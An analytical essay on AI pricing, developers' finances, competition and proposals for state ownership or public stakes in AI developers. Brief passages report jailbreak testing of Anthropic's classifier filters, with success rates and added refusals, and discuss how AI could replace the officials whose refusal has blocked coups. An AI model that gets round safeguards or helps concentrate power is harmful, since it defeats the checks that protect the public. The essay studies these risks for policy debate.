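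The price of a token is a poor guide to the price of a job. An AI agent that repairs software rereads the same files many times and writes much less than it reads. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that, at the list prices of the Chinese model Kimi K3, the tokens an agent wrote made up less than 4% of all the tokens in a job but at least half of the bill.

Suppose a job on GPT-6 Sol reads 900,000 stored tokens and 60,000 new ones, and writes 40,000. The job costs 70 cents, 40 of them for the written tokens. A successor then halves every price per token but writes three times as much, so the same job costs 75 cents. By that time a small model may do the job for 10 cents. The price per token has fallen by 50%, the price of the job on the best model has risen by 7%, and the price of the old level of capability has fallen by 86%. Failures also add to the price, and a model that fails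 one job in three costs 50% more per completed job than per attempt.

### How fast prices have fallen

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated what it cost to reach a given score on three tests between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price then on offer. They dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, and fitted the equation

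log(price) = a + b × log(score/(1 − score)) + c × time.

The price of achieving the same score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on graduate-level science questions, 11.7 on competition mathematics and 4.7 on software repair. The software estimate comes from only 13 data points, and its margin of error is wide enough that the price may have risen.

Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model on a given test rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because new record holders were larger and wrote more before answering. This range is rough because each test had only five to seven record holders. Gundlach and colleagues warn that if this continues, only customers with large budgets may be able to use the best models.

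Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated a much slower fall between January 2025 and July 2026. At constant capability, the price of a token fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The estimate combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from scores on many tests. Models already on sale became only 7% cheaper a year, so most of the fall came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price. The price at constant capability did not fall at all from January to July 2026.

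| What the customer buys | Period | Yearly change in price | Estimate by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A token from the same model | Jan 2025 – Jul 2026 | Down 7% | Zhu |
| A token at constant capability | Jan 2025 – Jul 2026 | Down about 40% | Zhu |
| A constant test score, at the best value on offer | Apr 2024 – Nov 2025 | Down 79% to 91% | Gundlach and colleagues |
| The record-holding model's run of the same test | Apr 2024 – Nov 2025 | Up 3 to 18 times | Gundlach and colleagues |

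Part of the gap arises because Gundlach and colleagues tracked the best-value models while Zhu tracked the whole market. But when Zhu tracked only the cheapest model above a fixed standard, its price still fell by just 37% or 57% a year, depending on the standard. Zhu's figure is also lower because it includes the months of 2026 when prices were flat, which came after the other study ended.

Cheap models may also have trained on the test questions, which would make them look more capable than they are. Zhu found a pattern consistent with this in six of the nine tests he had the data to check. Without those six, the estimated price decline shrinks to about 30% a year. The same problem could inflate Gundlach and colleagues' figures, which each rely on a single test. The true figure for a typical business customer is probably closer to Zhu's, although prices may fall much faster for a customer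 who has a narrow, well-defined task and shops around.

Earlier estimates were higher still. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the token price of a fixed level of performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, but token prices do not account for newer models using more tokens. Emberson and Roodman (2026), also writing for Epoch AI, adjusted for this and found that the cost of completing tasks to a given standard had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu could not confirm or refute that figure, having only one measurement of how many tokens each model used, from the summer of 2026. The November revision of Zhu's paper withdrew an earlier result on the price per completed task, which had applied that measurement to all earlier months.

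These price falls would support the case for private control only if competition caused them. Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure competition's share by looking separately at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so sellers cannot charge much more than the cost of computing. On the science questions, prices fell by a factor of 5.3 for all models and 4.6 for open-weight ones. The ratio between the two, about 1.15, is their estimate of the effect of shrinking profit margins. On mathematics, the ratio is 2.5. Better methods accounted for a factor of roughly 3 on both tests, and cheaper hardware for about 1.4.

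The margins of error are wide enough that the true effect of shrinking profits could be zero. Competition also gives developers a reason to find better methods, but this calculation counts the effect of those methods under technology. A public developer could have adopted many of the same methods, but price data cannot show whether it would have invented them as fast.

### What Anthropic's accounts show about a unit sold

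Anthropic's prospectus makes it possible to compare its prices with its costs. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that the company spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.29 billion. That left 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, or 66 cents after marketing and fees to partners. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in total, including at least $5.93 billion on training, research and its own use of Claude. Overall, it made an operating loss of $693 million.

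So the average sale brought in several times what it cost to serve. Anthropic's stated cost could be too low, since the company runs its computing as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides the capacity between uses. But even if serving had cost twice the stated amount, 71 cents of each dollar would have been left.

Anthropic's sales that did not depend on usage, which include subscriptions, covered their serving costs as a group. They brought in about $3.3 billion, a fifth of revenue, which is more than the $2.38 billion Anthropic spent on serving all its paying customers. This comparison bears on the common suspicion that subscriptions lose money, which an average across all products could hide. Individual heavy users can still cost far more than they pay.

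The cost of one *additional* sale is harder to work out. When demand exceeds its capacity, Anthropic either buys short-term computing at a higher price per unit or takes chips away from research. Serving an extra customer may therefore cost much more than 15 cents per dollar of revenue in a busy month, but almost nothing when chips are idle.

Outsiders' estimates before the filing were far off. PitchBook put Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, at about 44%. A regulator that set prices from such estimates would have made a large error.

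Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Total computing costs rose to about 58% of revenue, from 55% in the first half. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* concludes that running the models had become less efficient, presumably because temporary discounts from a supplier had ended. That may be right, but the extra computing could equally have gone into training, which would not necessarily have changed the margin on each sale.

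### Whether investors are paying for low prices

*The Drugs Are Taking Hold* (2025), a blog essay, compared AI pricing to a drug dealer's free first sample. It predicted that customers would later pay more because prices would rise and because they would need to use more AI.

The comparison fitted the industry when it appeared. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* reports that Anthropic's gross margin in 2024 was minus 94%, meaning it spent $1.94 on servers for every dollar it took from customers. In the first half of 2025 its revenue covered about 35% of its operating costs, and investors paid for the rest. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* relays leaked accounts showing that OpenAI was in a similar position that year, with revenue of $13.07 billion covering about 38% of its $34 billion in costs.

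By the first half of 2026, Anthropic's investors were covering very little of its costs. Prices about 4% higher would have eliminated the operating loss if no customers had left. Anthropic got there without a general price rise, as its revenue grew fourteenfold in a year while the cost of serving customers only slightly more than doubled. In September 2026, the company said its model Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 about 25% less for typical work than Fable 5, without reducing its margins.

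The prediction about larger doses was more accurate, since newer models do use more tokens per job. Customers did not get all the savings. Serving models cost Anthropic 88 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 15 cents a year later, yet Zhu's index of market prices stayed flat over the first seven months of 2026. At least in that period, Anthropic seems to have kept much of the gain and spent it on research. It could do this because customers wanted more computing than it had to sell.

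Future prices depend heavily on whether that shortage lasts. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, while the company's revenue at its third-quarter pace is about $68 billion a year. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* concludes that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its spending.

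A company cannot raise prices just because it has large bills. If demand is lower than expected, Anthropic will still have to pay for its unused chips. It and any rivals in the same position would then gain from selling those chips' output at almost any price. Customers would pay less, and investors and lenders would bear the loss. Prices would be more likely to rise afterwards, if some developers failed and the survivors faced less competition. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimate that a 1% price cut raises use by only slightly more than 1% in the short run. Price cuts therefore bring in hardly any extra revenue, so a price war would be a poor way to pay off computing contracts.

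### Competition below the frontier and at it

Customers who can accept less than the best model have plenty of choice. Demirer and colleagues studied records from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. They found that the number of models and sellers grew rapidly and that the leading models changed often. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones of the same measured intelligence.

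A price gap that large is odd in a competitive market. Some customers may be paying for things the tests don't measure, such as reliability, support or a supplier their security department already trusts. Others may find switching too much trouble. Changing supplier can take minutes, but a company that has spent months fitting its instructions and checks to one model must test everything again. Demirer and colleagues found that more firms now use several models, although most still do the bulk of their work on one.

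Anthropic's weak third quarter suggests that customers switch providers when quality declines. But those who need the best model have few alternatives, because the top-scoring models are closed and come from a handful of companies.

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) describe fierce competition among leading developers but expect economies of scale to push the market towards concentration. One of their concerns is tipping, where an early lead brings in the money and customers that extend it. The lead has changed hands often, which is evidence against tipping so far. But Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. If that is true, the first developer to do so could get far ahead of the others, and past changes of leader would be a poor guide to future competition.

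Korinek and Vipra, like Narechania and Sitaraman, worry about companies that operate in several layers of the industry. Suppliers already take a large share of developers' spending. About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Anthropic spent roughly $3 billion on marketing and partner fees in the first half of 2026, more than it spent serving customers. Most of the industry's spending on AI hardware goes to Nvidia, whose margins are relatively high, as Epoch AI notes. Competition among developers does little to reduce these costs, and a public developer that rented the same chips would pay them too.

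### Service quality

Customers notice an outage at once, but a gradual decline in quality is harder to detect because a model can answer the same question differently each time. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's systems made some of Claude's answers worse. Users complained but could not easily prove that anything had changed. Anthropic later reported that the faults affected 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour.

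A shortage of computing capacity can lower quality without changing the posted price. In August 2025 Anthropic introduced weekly usage limits for subscribers, citing a customer on a $200 plan who had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. If a developer cuts the allowance on a $20 subscription by a quarter, a customer who used all of it pays a third more per unit of use. Zhu's index would not include this increase because it covers only sales by the token.

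A model update can also hurt customers without making the model less capable. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the later version put formatting marks around its code. A person could delete the marks in seconds, but software that ran the answers automatically would fail.

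Developers sell businesses dated model versions that do not change, but eventually withdraw them to free computing power for newer models. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers within days because so many objected. Subscribers could force this reversal because they were numerous and could cancel. A hospital whose software depends on one old model has less influence, unless the developer has agreed by contract to keep the model available for a set period.

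Data retention sets some customers' interests against the public's. A developer that keeps records of conversations can search them for an attack spread across many innocent-looking requests, but a law firm may be unable to use a model whose developer keeps confidential documents. Mowshowitz thinks problems with data retention on Fable probably contributed to Anthropic's weak third quarter, but nobody has separated their effect from the effect of the company's disappointing models.

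Anthropic has measured both sides of this kind of conflict for one safeguard. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested filters that check requests and answers for help with making weapons such as pathogens. Of 10,000 prompts written to get around Claude's safeguards, 86% succeeded without the filters and 4.4% with them. The filters also raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points, or about one request in 260, and increased the computing needed for each answer by 23.7%. A customer survey would record the complaint of a biology student whose product is slightly worse because of such a refusal, but it would miss the benefit to people who have never used Claude and are a little safer from an attack.

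### Who pays for a safeguard that rivals do not match

At Anthropic's costs in the first half of 2026, a 23.7% rise in the cost of serving customers would take about 3.5 cents out of each dollar of revenue. Anthropic has since reported a version of the filters that needs only about 1% more computing. Other safeguards may stay expensive, in which case who pays for them depends on what competitors do.

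A standard model of two competing sellers shows how. Suppose every customer buys one subscription, and let t be the most that anyone would pay extra to have their favourite developer. Customers' preferences are spread evenly between the two developers, whose costs per customer are c₁ and c₂. The first developer's most profitable price is

p₁ = t + (2c₁ + c₂)/3,

and the second developer's is the same with the costs swapped. If t is $15 and serving a customer costs either developer $5 a month, both charge $20.

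Now the first developer adds a safeguard that costs $1 per customer. It raises its price to $20.67, so its customers pay two-thirds of the cost and its owners pay the rest. It also loses a few customers, and its profit falls by about 4%. The rival raises its price by 33 cents, to $20.33, without making its service any safer, and earns about 4% more.

The loss is larger when customers see little difference between the products. If t is only $3 and the cost of serving is $17, both developers again start at $20, but the careful one now loses 21% of its profit by adding the safeguard. If a law makes both developers add it, both charge $21, so customers pay the whole cost and neither developer loses any profit, provided no customer gives up AI.

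The costs of safety research and delay do not rise with each additional customer, so in this model they do not change the price. Either the developer's owners bear them or the developer cuts something else. Anthropic's computing for safety research cost at most $540 million, or about 3% of its revenue, in the first half of 2026. Even if every developer spent that share and passed the full cost on to customers, prices would rise once by about 3%, far less than they have fallen in a typical recent year.

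Getting every developer to spend money on safety is harder. A business that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can remove the model's safeguards and need not pay for anyone's safety research. A regulated developer can pass on less of its safety costs the more easily its customers can switch to such models or to a foreign developer the law doesn't cover.

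## State ownership, public stakes and publicly run developers

A government that wants to do more than regulate private developers can take them over, buy shares in them or run its own developer. Each option puts different people in charge of safety and prices, though all three are often called nationalisation.

| Arrangement | Who decides on safety | Who sets prices | Who gets the profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
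| Takeover or single national project | Officials under the president or a minister | Officials or a regulator | The state, which also bears the losses |
| Public stake in private developers | The managers, unless the state's shares carry enough votes | The managers, with the same exception | The state, in proportion to its shares |
| Public developer beside private ones | The public body, for its own models only | The public body, for its own models only | Usually nobody, since it sells at cost or gives models away |

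### The argument for a takeover

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a takeover in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The leading developers would merge into it more or less voluntarily, perhaps as defence contractors, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He offers this mainly as a forecast, but he also thinks it is the only sane option. The argument runs:

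1. Developers inside a single project no longer race one another, so the project can delay a model when tests look worrying.
2. A state cares about harm to the whole public, so it will use the extra time for safety.
3. Only a state can protect the technology from foreign spies, and a thief can run a stolen model without safeguards.
4. A takeover therefore makes AI safer than private control does.

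Baig and Annett reach a similar conclusion by analogy with nuclear technology. In The Business Times's summary, states everywhere control nuclear technology because it can produce both electricity and bombs, and AI may deserve the same treatment. But private companies own most American reactors, and a private company handled the purchase of Russia's weapons uranium. The US government reserves only finished weapons for itself. The analogy therefore supports licensing and inspection at least as well as state ownership, except for an AI system that is itself a weapon.

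In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose that the US government take over the two companies only if they fail. Each company would be split in two. Congress would oversee the research side as it does the national laboratories, and public utilities would run the data centres at regulated prices. *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (Jacobin, 2026) likewise argues that taxpayers who rescue the industry should own it.

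In an August 2026 essay, Schneier and Sanders doubted that AI companies could ever make money on each sale. Anthropic's prospectus has since shown a large margin, and investors bought $81.3 billion of its shares in November. Anthropic has promised $895 billion of spending, so a crash could still happen, and a government takeover would then be cheap. Without a crash it would be expensive, because the US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. Anthropic alone was worth $1.5 trillion at its flotation price, while Schneier and Sanders put Congress's whole research portfolio at $200 billion.

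### Whether one project would end the race

The race models partly support the claim that a merger would allow more caution. In the illustration where every developer suffers from an accident, going from five developers to two (say, one American and one Chinese) cuts the share of resources put into speed from 29% to 20%.

But two governments may fear each other's success more than five companies do. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, if μ is 1, five teams with an enmity of 0.4 face the same 50% chance of disaster as two teams with an enmity of 1. If the companies mind a rival's success less than 40% as much as the governments do, merging the companies into two national projects makes disaster more likely.

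Aschenbrenner thinks a national project could pool the country's chips and scientists, build a clear lead over China and then spend some of that lead on safety. In his example of how this could go wrong, the project's leaders consider a three-month delay after ambiguous safety tests, but then hear that China has stolen their model and is racing ahead. He says he isn't confident a government would handle this competently.

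A takeover could also worsen the race with China. The Cairo Review argues that the more Americans treat AI as a decisive military asset, the more Beijing will regard American developers as part of a security project and pull its own developers closer to the state. The two governments could still agree to slow down together, and they might find that easier if each controlled its country's developers. But the benefit would come from the agreement, which they could also enforce on private companies by law.

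### How careful states have been with dangerous technology

The American nuclear weapons complex is the most relevant precedent, because it was a state project in a race with a foreign rival. The government owned the plants and contractors ran them. At the Hanford plutonium site in Washington state, about a million gallons of radioactive waste leaked from underground tanks. In December 1949, operators there deliberately released radioactive iodine for an experiment on detecting Soviet plutonium production. People living nearby did not learn of the release until 1986.

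Congress did not create an independent safety board for the nuclear weapons plants until 1988, and the board can only make recommendations. The government estimates that cleaning up the complex will cost more than $500 billion. State ownership doesn't explain all of the damage, since much of it dates from years when private industry also dumped waste freely. But secrecy and military urgency made the damage easier to hide, and a national AI project would probably involve both.

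The state could also be slow to adopt a safeguard that its own engineers recommended. In *Command and Control* (2013), Eric Schlosser describes how engineers at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, urged the government in 1974 to refit or retire older bombs that might detonate in an accident such as a fire. Many of the bombs stayed in service through the 1980s because the armed forces put money and readiness first. None detonated by accident, so the accident record alone would not have revealed the problem.

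The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme from 1947, also promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. In hearings that began in 1972, some of its own experts testified about their doubts over emergency cooling systems, doubts the commission had played down. Congress split up the commission in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

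The Atomic Energy Commission assured people living downwind of its Nevada test site that fallout posed no danger to them. A federal judge found the government negligent in 1984, but an appeals court reversed the ruling in 1987 because the law protects the government from lawsuits over policy decisions. A company's losses in a lawsuit are limited to what the company is worth, but the government owed no damages at all in this case. Congress approved compensation in 1990, more than thirty years after much of the exposure.

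A milder version of the same problem occurs in everyday regulation. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities under American clean air and drinking water laws. Public power plants and hospitals were about 9% more likely than private ones to break the air rules, and about 20% less likely to be fined when they did. Public water utilities had about 14% more health violations than private ones.

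Konisky and Teodoro suggest that a public body can appeal to politicians when a rule is expensive to follow, and that fines deter it less because no owner loses money. The statistics may not account for every difference between public and private facilities, but a government that owned a developer should expect its inspectors to have more trouble getting it to comply than they would with a private one.

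The US Navy's reactors are the best evidence that states can run dangerous technology very safely. The Navy has run hundreds of them since the 1950s and reports no reactor accident. But it took an unusual organisation to do so. The crew live beside the reactor, so a fault would hurt them first. The programme's director serves for eight years, which gives some protection from political pressure, and its founder, Hyman Rickover, stayed for more than thirty. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which examines a US government takeover, similarly treats safety as something to design into the project and recommends seven features.

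### Keeping secrets and keeping staff

A state can vet researchers, guard data centres with soldiers and use its intelligence agencies against spies, all of which private companies find difficult or impossible. Aschenbrenner considers this reason enough for a government project. Anthropic delayed a training run for more than a month to improve its security, which suggests that private protection had gaps.

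Governments have lost vital secrets too. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the American plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a copy in 1949. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency, and criminals used one of them in an attack that disrupted British hospitals. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that a national project built from existing components might contain hidden Chinese devices, and that moving the supply chains to the United States would take years. A government would probably still protect secrets better than a company would, but a single project would put them all in one place.

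The government would also have to keep the researchers. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, an anonymous former technical worker at a frontier developer, imagines the government forcing Anthropic to remove its model's refusals. A few senior safety researchers leave, the remaining teams slow down, and investors and customers begin to worry. The government rescues the company, adds security clearances and reporting rules, and ends up controlling a developer that is no longer at the frontier.

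Low public pay would make top researchers more likely to leave. jhallard estimates that a top researcher may earn 50 times as much as a good one, while Schneier and Sanders would bring pay into line with the civil service. According to The Cairo Review, even Beijing has reason to avoid seizing its leading developers, because those companies might lose their best researchers. But if AI comes to do most of the research, losing a few people will matter less, and a state takeover that would fail today might succeed in a few years.

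Customers would probably wait longer for new models. Aschenbrenner expects security needs to dominate the first stage of the project, with private companies developing civilian uses afterwards, much as Boeing used its experience with bombers to develop the 707 airliner. People who think current development is too fast may welcome the delay, but for a hospital or a small business it would be a loss of service that would not show up in price comparisons.

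### Concentration of power

Aschenbrenner argues that people who distrust the state should distrust company bosses more. If superintelligence becomes a decisive weapon, he would rather put it under a government restrained by courts, elections and a constitution than under an executive whom almost nobody can remove. He thinks these institutions have proved themselves over centuries, and he cites generals who refuse illegal orders as a further restraint.

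That restraint depends on the state needing people to carry out its orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal has stopped past attempts to seize power. Aschenbrenner makes the same point about companies, writing that a chief executive could attempt a coup without staff once AI had replaced most of them. The argument applies equally to a president who controls the only project. If several developers had similar capabilities, other people would at least have the means to detect and resist such an attempt.

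Secrecy would weaken the remaining restraints. Harry Truman did not know about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, until he became president. Aschenbrenner suggests requiring Senate approval for the new project's leaders. That would help, but senators could confirm a director and still know very little about what the project was building.

Free-market critics also fear political favouritism. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that officials would choose which companies and technical methods to support, ending the trial and error through which markets find better products. This is a good objection to a single state-run project, which could neglect a promising safeguard because its director preferred another. It is weaker against profit-sharing, which Thierer also condemns,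 because a state that only collects dividends doesn't have to choose between companies or methods.

The fear also appears on the left. A writer in the socialist magazine Jacobin (2026) calls it close to fantasy to assume that state ownership would make AI reflect the will of the people, and notes that Trump also wants the government to own shares.

### What the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic

Amodei (2026) says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks. The dispute that followed shows what the Department of War wanted from a developer the government did not own.

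In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Amodei refused to drop two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. He objected to the weapons partly because he thought current models were too unreliable for them. He offered joint research to improve reliability, but said the Pentagon had not accepted. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by Common Dreams, said the military would not let any company dictate its operational decisions.

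Parnell's position has a democratic basis, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. The technical objection remains, because a lawful weapon can still kill the wrong people when its software fails.

In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed it to stop its contractors from using Claude in military work. Anthropic challenged both labels. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck one down as retaliation for the company's public statements, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law behind the first label concerns sabotage by an adversary, while the law behind the label that was upheld covers manipulation by "any person".

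The Washington court did not require any sign of malice. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges found it sufficient that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory send updates, even though the government had dropped its claim that the company could alter the military's version after delivery. The law firm warns that the same reasoning might apply to a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection.

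Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. In an interview on 20 November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, said the company was "definitely" still a risk (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He complained that its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, far more than the two exceptions Amodei described.

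Anthropic kept its limits and claims to have lost billions of dollars of business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. If the Pentagon had owned the company, it could have removed those limits. The dispute is strong evidence against assuming that a public owner would always choose more caution. It involves only one department under one president, and a health or energy ministry might have asked for stricter limits. But Aschenbrenner's project would belong to the national security agencies, so the Pentagon's conduct is a fair guide to that proposal.

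The dispute is also an early test of jhallard's scenario. So far the pressure has not set off a spiral of departures and lost funding. Anthropic's revenue grew quickly, and investors valued it at $1.5 trillion eight months after the blacklisting. But the Pentagon only excluded the company from its contracts and never forced it to retrain a model.

### Public stakes: sharing profits and influencing safety

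Senator Bernie Sanders wants the largest AI companies to hand over half their stock to a public fund. He argued in The New York Times (2026) that the companies had built their models from the work of millions of people without permission or payment. People's Policy Project (2026), a left-wing think tank, gives two further reasons: the shares' voting rights would let the government steer the companies' decisions, and the public would receive dividends or better-funded services.

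Owning half of the stock might not give the government control. If a fund received half of Anthropic's ordinary voting shares and the company's charter stayed the same, the fund would have about a quarter of the votes on general matters. The founders would still have 50.1%, and the trust would still choose most of the board. Sanders's law would have to override the charter to give the government the influence he wants.

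The proposals and precedents differ in whether they offer money, influence or both:

| Arrangement | Claim on profits | Formal influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sanders's plan | 50% | Votes, but their weight depends on each company's charter |
| The idea attributed to Altman | 5% | None if the shares carry no vote |
| US holding in Intel | About 10% | Very little |
| US "golden share" in US Steel | None | A veto over certain decisions |
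| OpenAI Foundation | About 26% | Appoints the board and can halt a release |
| Anthropic founders' charity pledge | About 10% | The founders keep control |

The US government acquired its stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already promised. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It can buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factories, which discourages Intel from doing so. A president can evidently put pressure on a company without the government owning shares, since Trump had publicly demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive two weeks before the deal. The chief executive kept his job after meeting Trump.

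When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the US government received a single share that pays no dividend but lets the president block steps such as closing certain plants or moving the headquarters. A similar share in an AI developer could let the government delay a release without taking any of the profits, but it would give the president the same opportunity for favouritism as a licence would.

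The last two rows of the table show companies creating funds of their own. Anthropic's founders own 12.6% of the company and have pledged 80% of that to charity. The pledge is about 10% of the company, twice the stake that Altman reportedly suggested for the public. But the founders and the OpenAI Foundation's directors choose the causes, whereas elected politicians would decide how to spend a public fund's dividends.

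A large stake in an AI developer creates a financial conflict of interest for a state that also regulates it. Suppose a safety rule costs a developer $10 billion in profit. The federal government would lose $2.1 billion in revenue from the 21% corporate tax. If it also owned 5% of the company, its share of the lost after-tax profit would bring its total loss to about $2.5 billion. If it owned half, as under Sanders's plan, it would lose about $6 billion. A 5% stake would therefore add little to the conflict that the tax already creates, but a 50% stake would nearly triple it.

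Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, warns that owning shares in AI companies would tempt the government to remove rules, suppress competition and promote AI where it does harm. His support for turning failed companies into public agencies is consistent with this concern, because an agency has no share price for officials to protect.

Norway tries to manage the conflict by separating the roles of owner and regulator. One ministry holds the state's two-thirds stake in the oil company Equinor, and another oversees the agency that inspects Equinor's platforms for safety. Thurber, Hults and Heller (2011), in *Exporting the "Norwegian Model"*, compared ten oil-producing countries and found that this separation works well mainly where institutions are already strong. A fund that could not give orders to the AI regulator would follow the same principle, but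 both would still answer to the same president.

A fund with votes in every large developer would also have a reason to discourage racing, since it gains nothing when one of its companies takes customers from another. For the same reason, it would gain from higher prices. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) estimated that American air fares were 3% to 7% higher because the same investors owned competing airlines, though other economists dispute the finding. A fund could tell its companies to slow down together without raising prices, but its managers would need instructions to put safety and customers ahead of returns.

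### Bostrom's open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes spreading ownership of AGI companies around the world and making nationalisation harder. People, pension funds and foreign governments could buy shares in one or more listed companies, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Some shares would carry many more votes than others. The host government would regulate the company and could stop an unsafe product, but it would promise not to seize the company or tax it punitively.

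Bostrom thinks this would be fairer than an American national project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 when one person owns everything. If all Americans shared a project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient for the world would be about 0.96. He estimates the coefficient for global share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. These figures measure ownership and are weak evidence about who would benefit from cheap or free access to the models. The gap in influence is also less certain than the gap in profits, because Anthropic's listing let people around the world buy shares but left the founders and the trust in charge.

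Shared ownership could also reduce a country's reason to race. In the simplest two-developer illustration, let each side own a fraction h of the other, so that the loser still receives part of the winner's prize. Each side then does best to put

s = (1 − 2h)/(3 − 4h)

of its resources into speed. With no shared ownership, s is 33%. With Bostrom's 20% it falls to 27%, and with a 5% holding it falls only to 32%. The accident risk is equal to s in this illustration, so large holdings would make a useful difference and small ones almost none.

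The effect depends on the loser believing that the winner will pay. A Chinese investor might reasonably doubt that the United States would keep sending dividends to a rival after building a decisive weapon. Bostrom writes that rivals may also keep their own projects even if they trust the United States to respect their shares, because it could still refuse to sell them the most capable AI. He thinks owning shares might still make them hurry less.

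Bostrom relies mostly on regulation for safety. The promise not to nationalise would reassure investors, who would pay about 10% less for a share if they saw a one-in-five chance of losing half their holding. But it would also remove the state's option of replacing reckless managers. Bostrom accepts that rules may be too slow for a fast-moving technology and suggests placing government representatives inside the company, though this would weaken the separation from the state that the model is meant to secure.

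### Public AI and Switzerland's Apertus

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, defines public AI as computing, data and models that the public owns and operates, together with utility-style regulation of private companies (quoted in Lockwood, *The National Security Case for Public AI*). The best-known working example is Apertus, a model that two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025.

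Apertus comes in two sizes, the larger with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Schneier (2026) estimates in *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* that this is perhaps a hundredth the size of the largest commercial models. The final training run took roughly six million hours of chip time, which would cost perhaps $15 million to $20 million to rent. That excludes salaries, failed experiments and the supercomputer, which Switzerland already owned. Anthropic spends at least $12 billion a year on computing for training, research and its own use of Claude, several hundred times the estimated rental cost of Apertus's final run.

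Apertus's capabilities are correspondingly modest. In its developers' tests, it did about as well on general knowledge and reasoning as Llama 3.1, a model of the same size that Meta had released more than a year earlier, but it did worse in mathematics and programming. Frontier systems have since moved much further ahead. A public project with a hundred times the money would do better, but Apertus is not evidence that a state could build a frontier system.

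Anyone can download Apertus for free and pay only for the computing needed to run it, and some chatbots based on it are also free. The public pays for training through taxes, so the low price doesn't show that public development is more efficient. Many private open-weight models are also free to download, so a public one can do little to lower prices.

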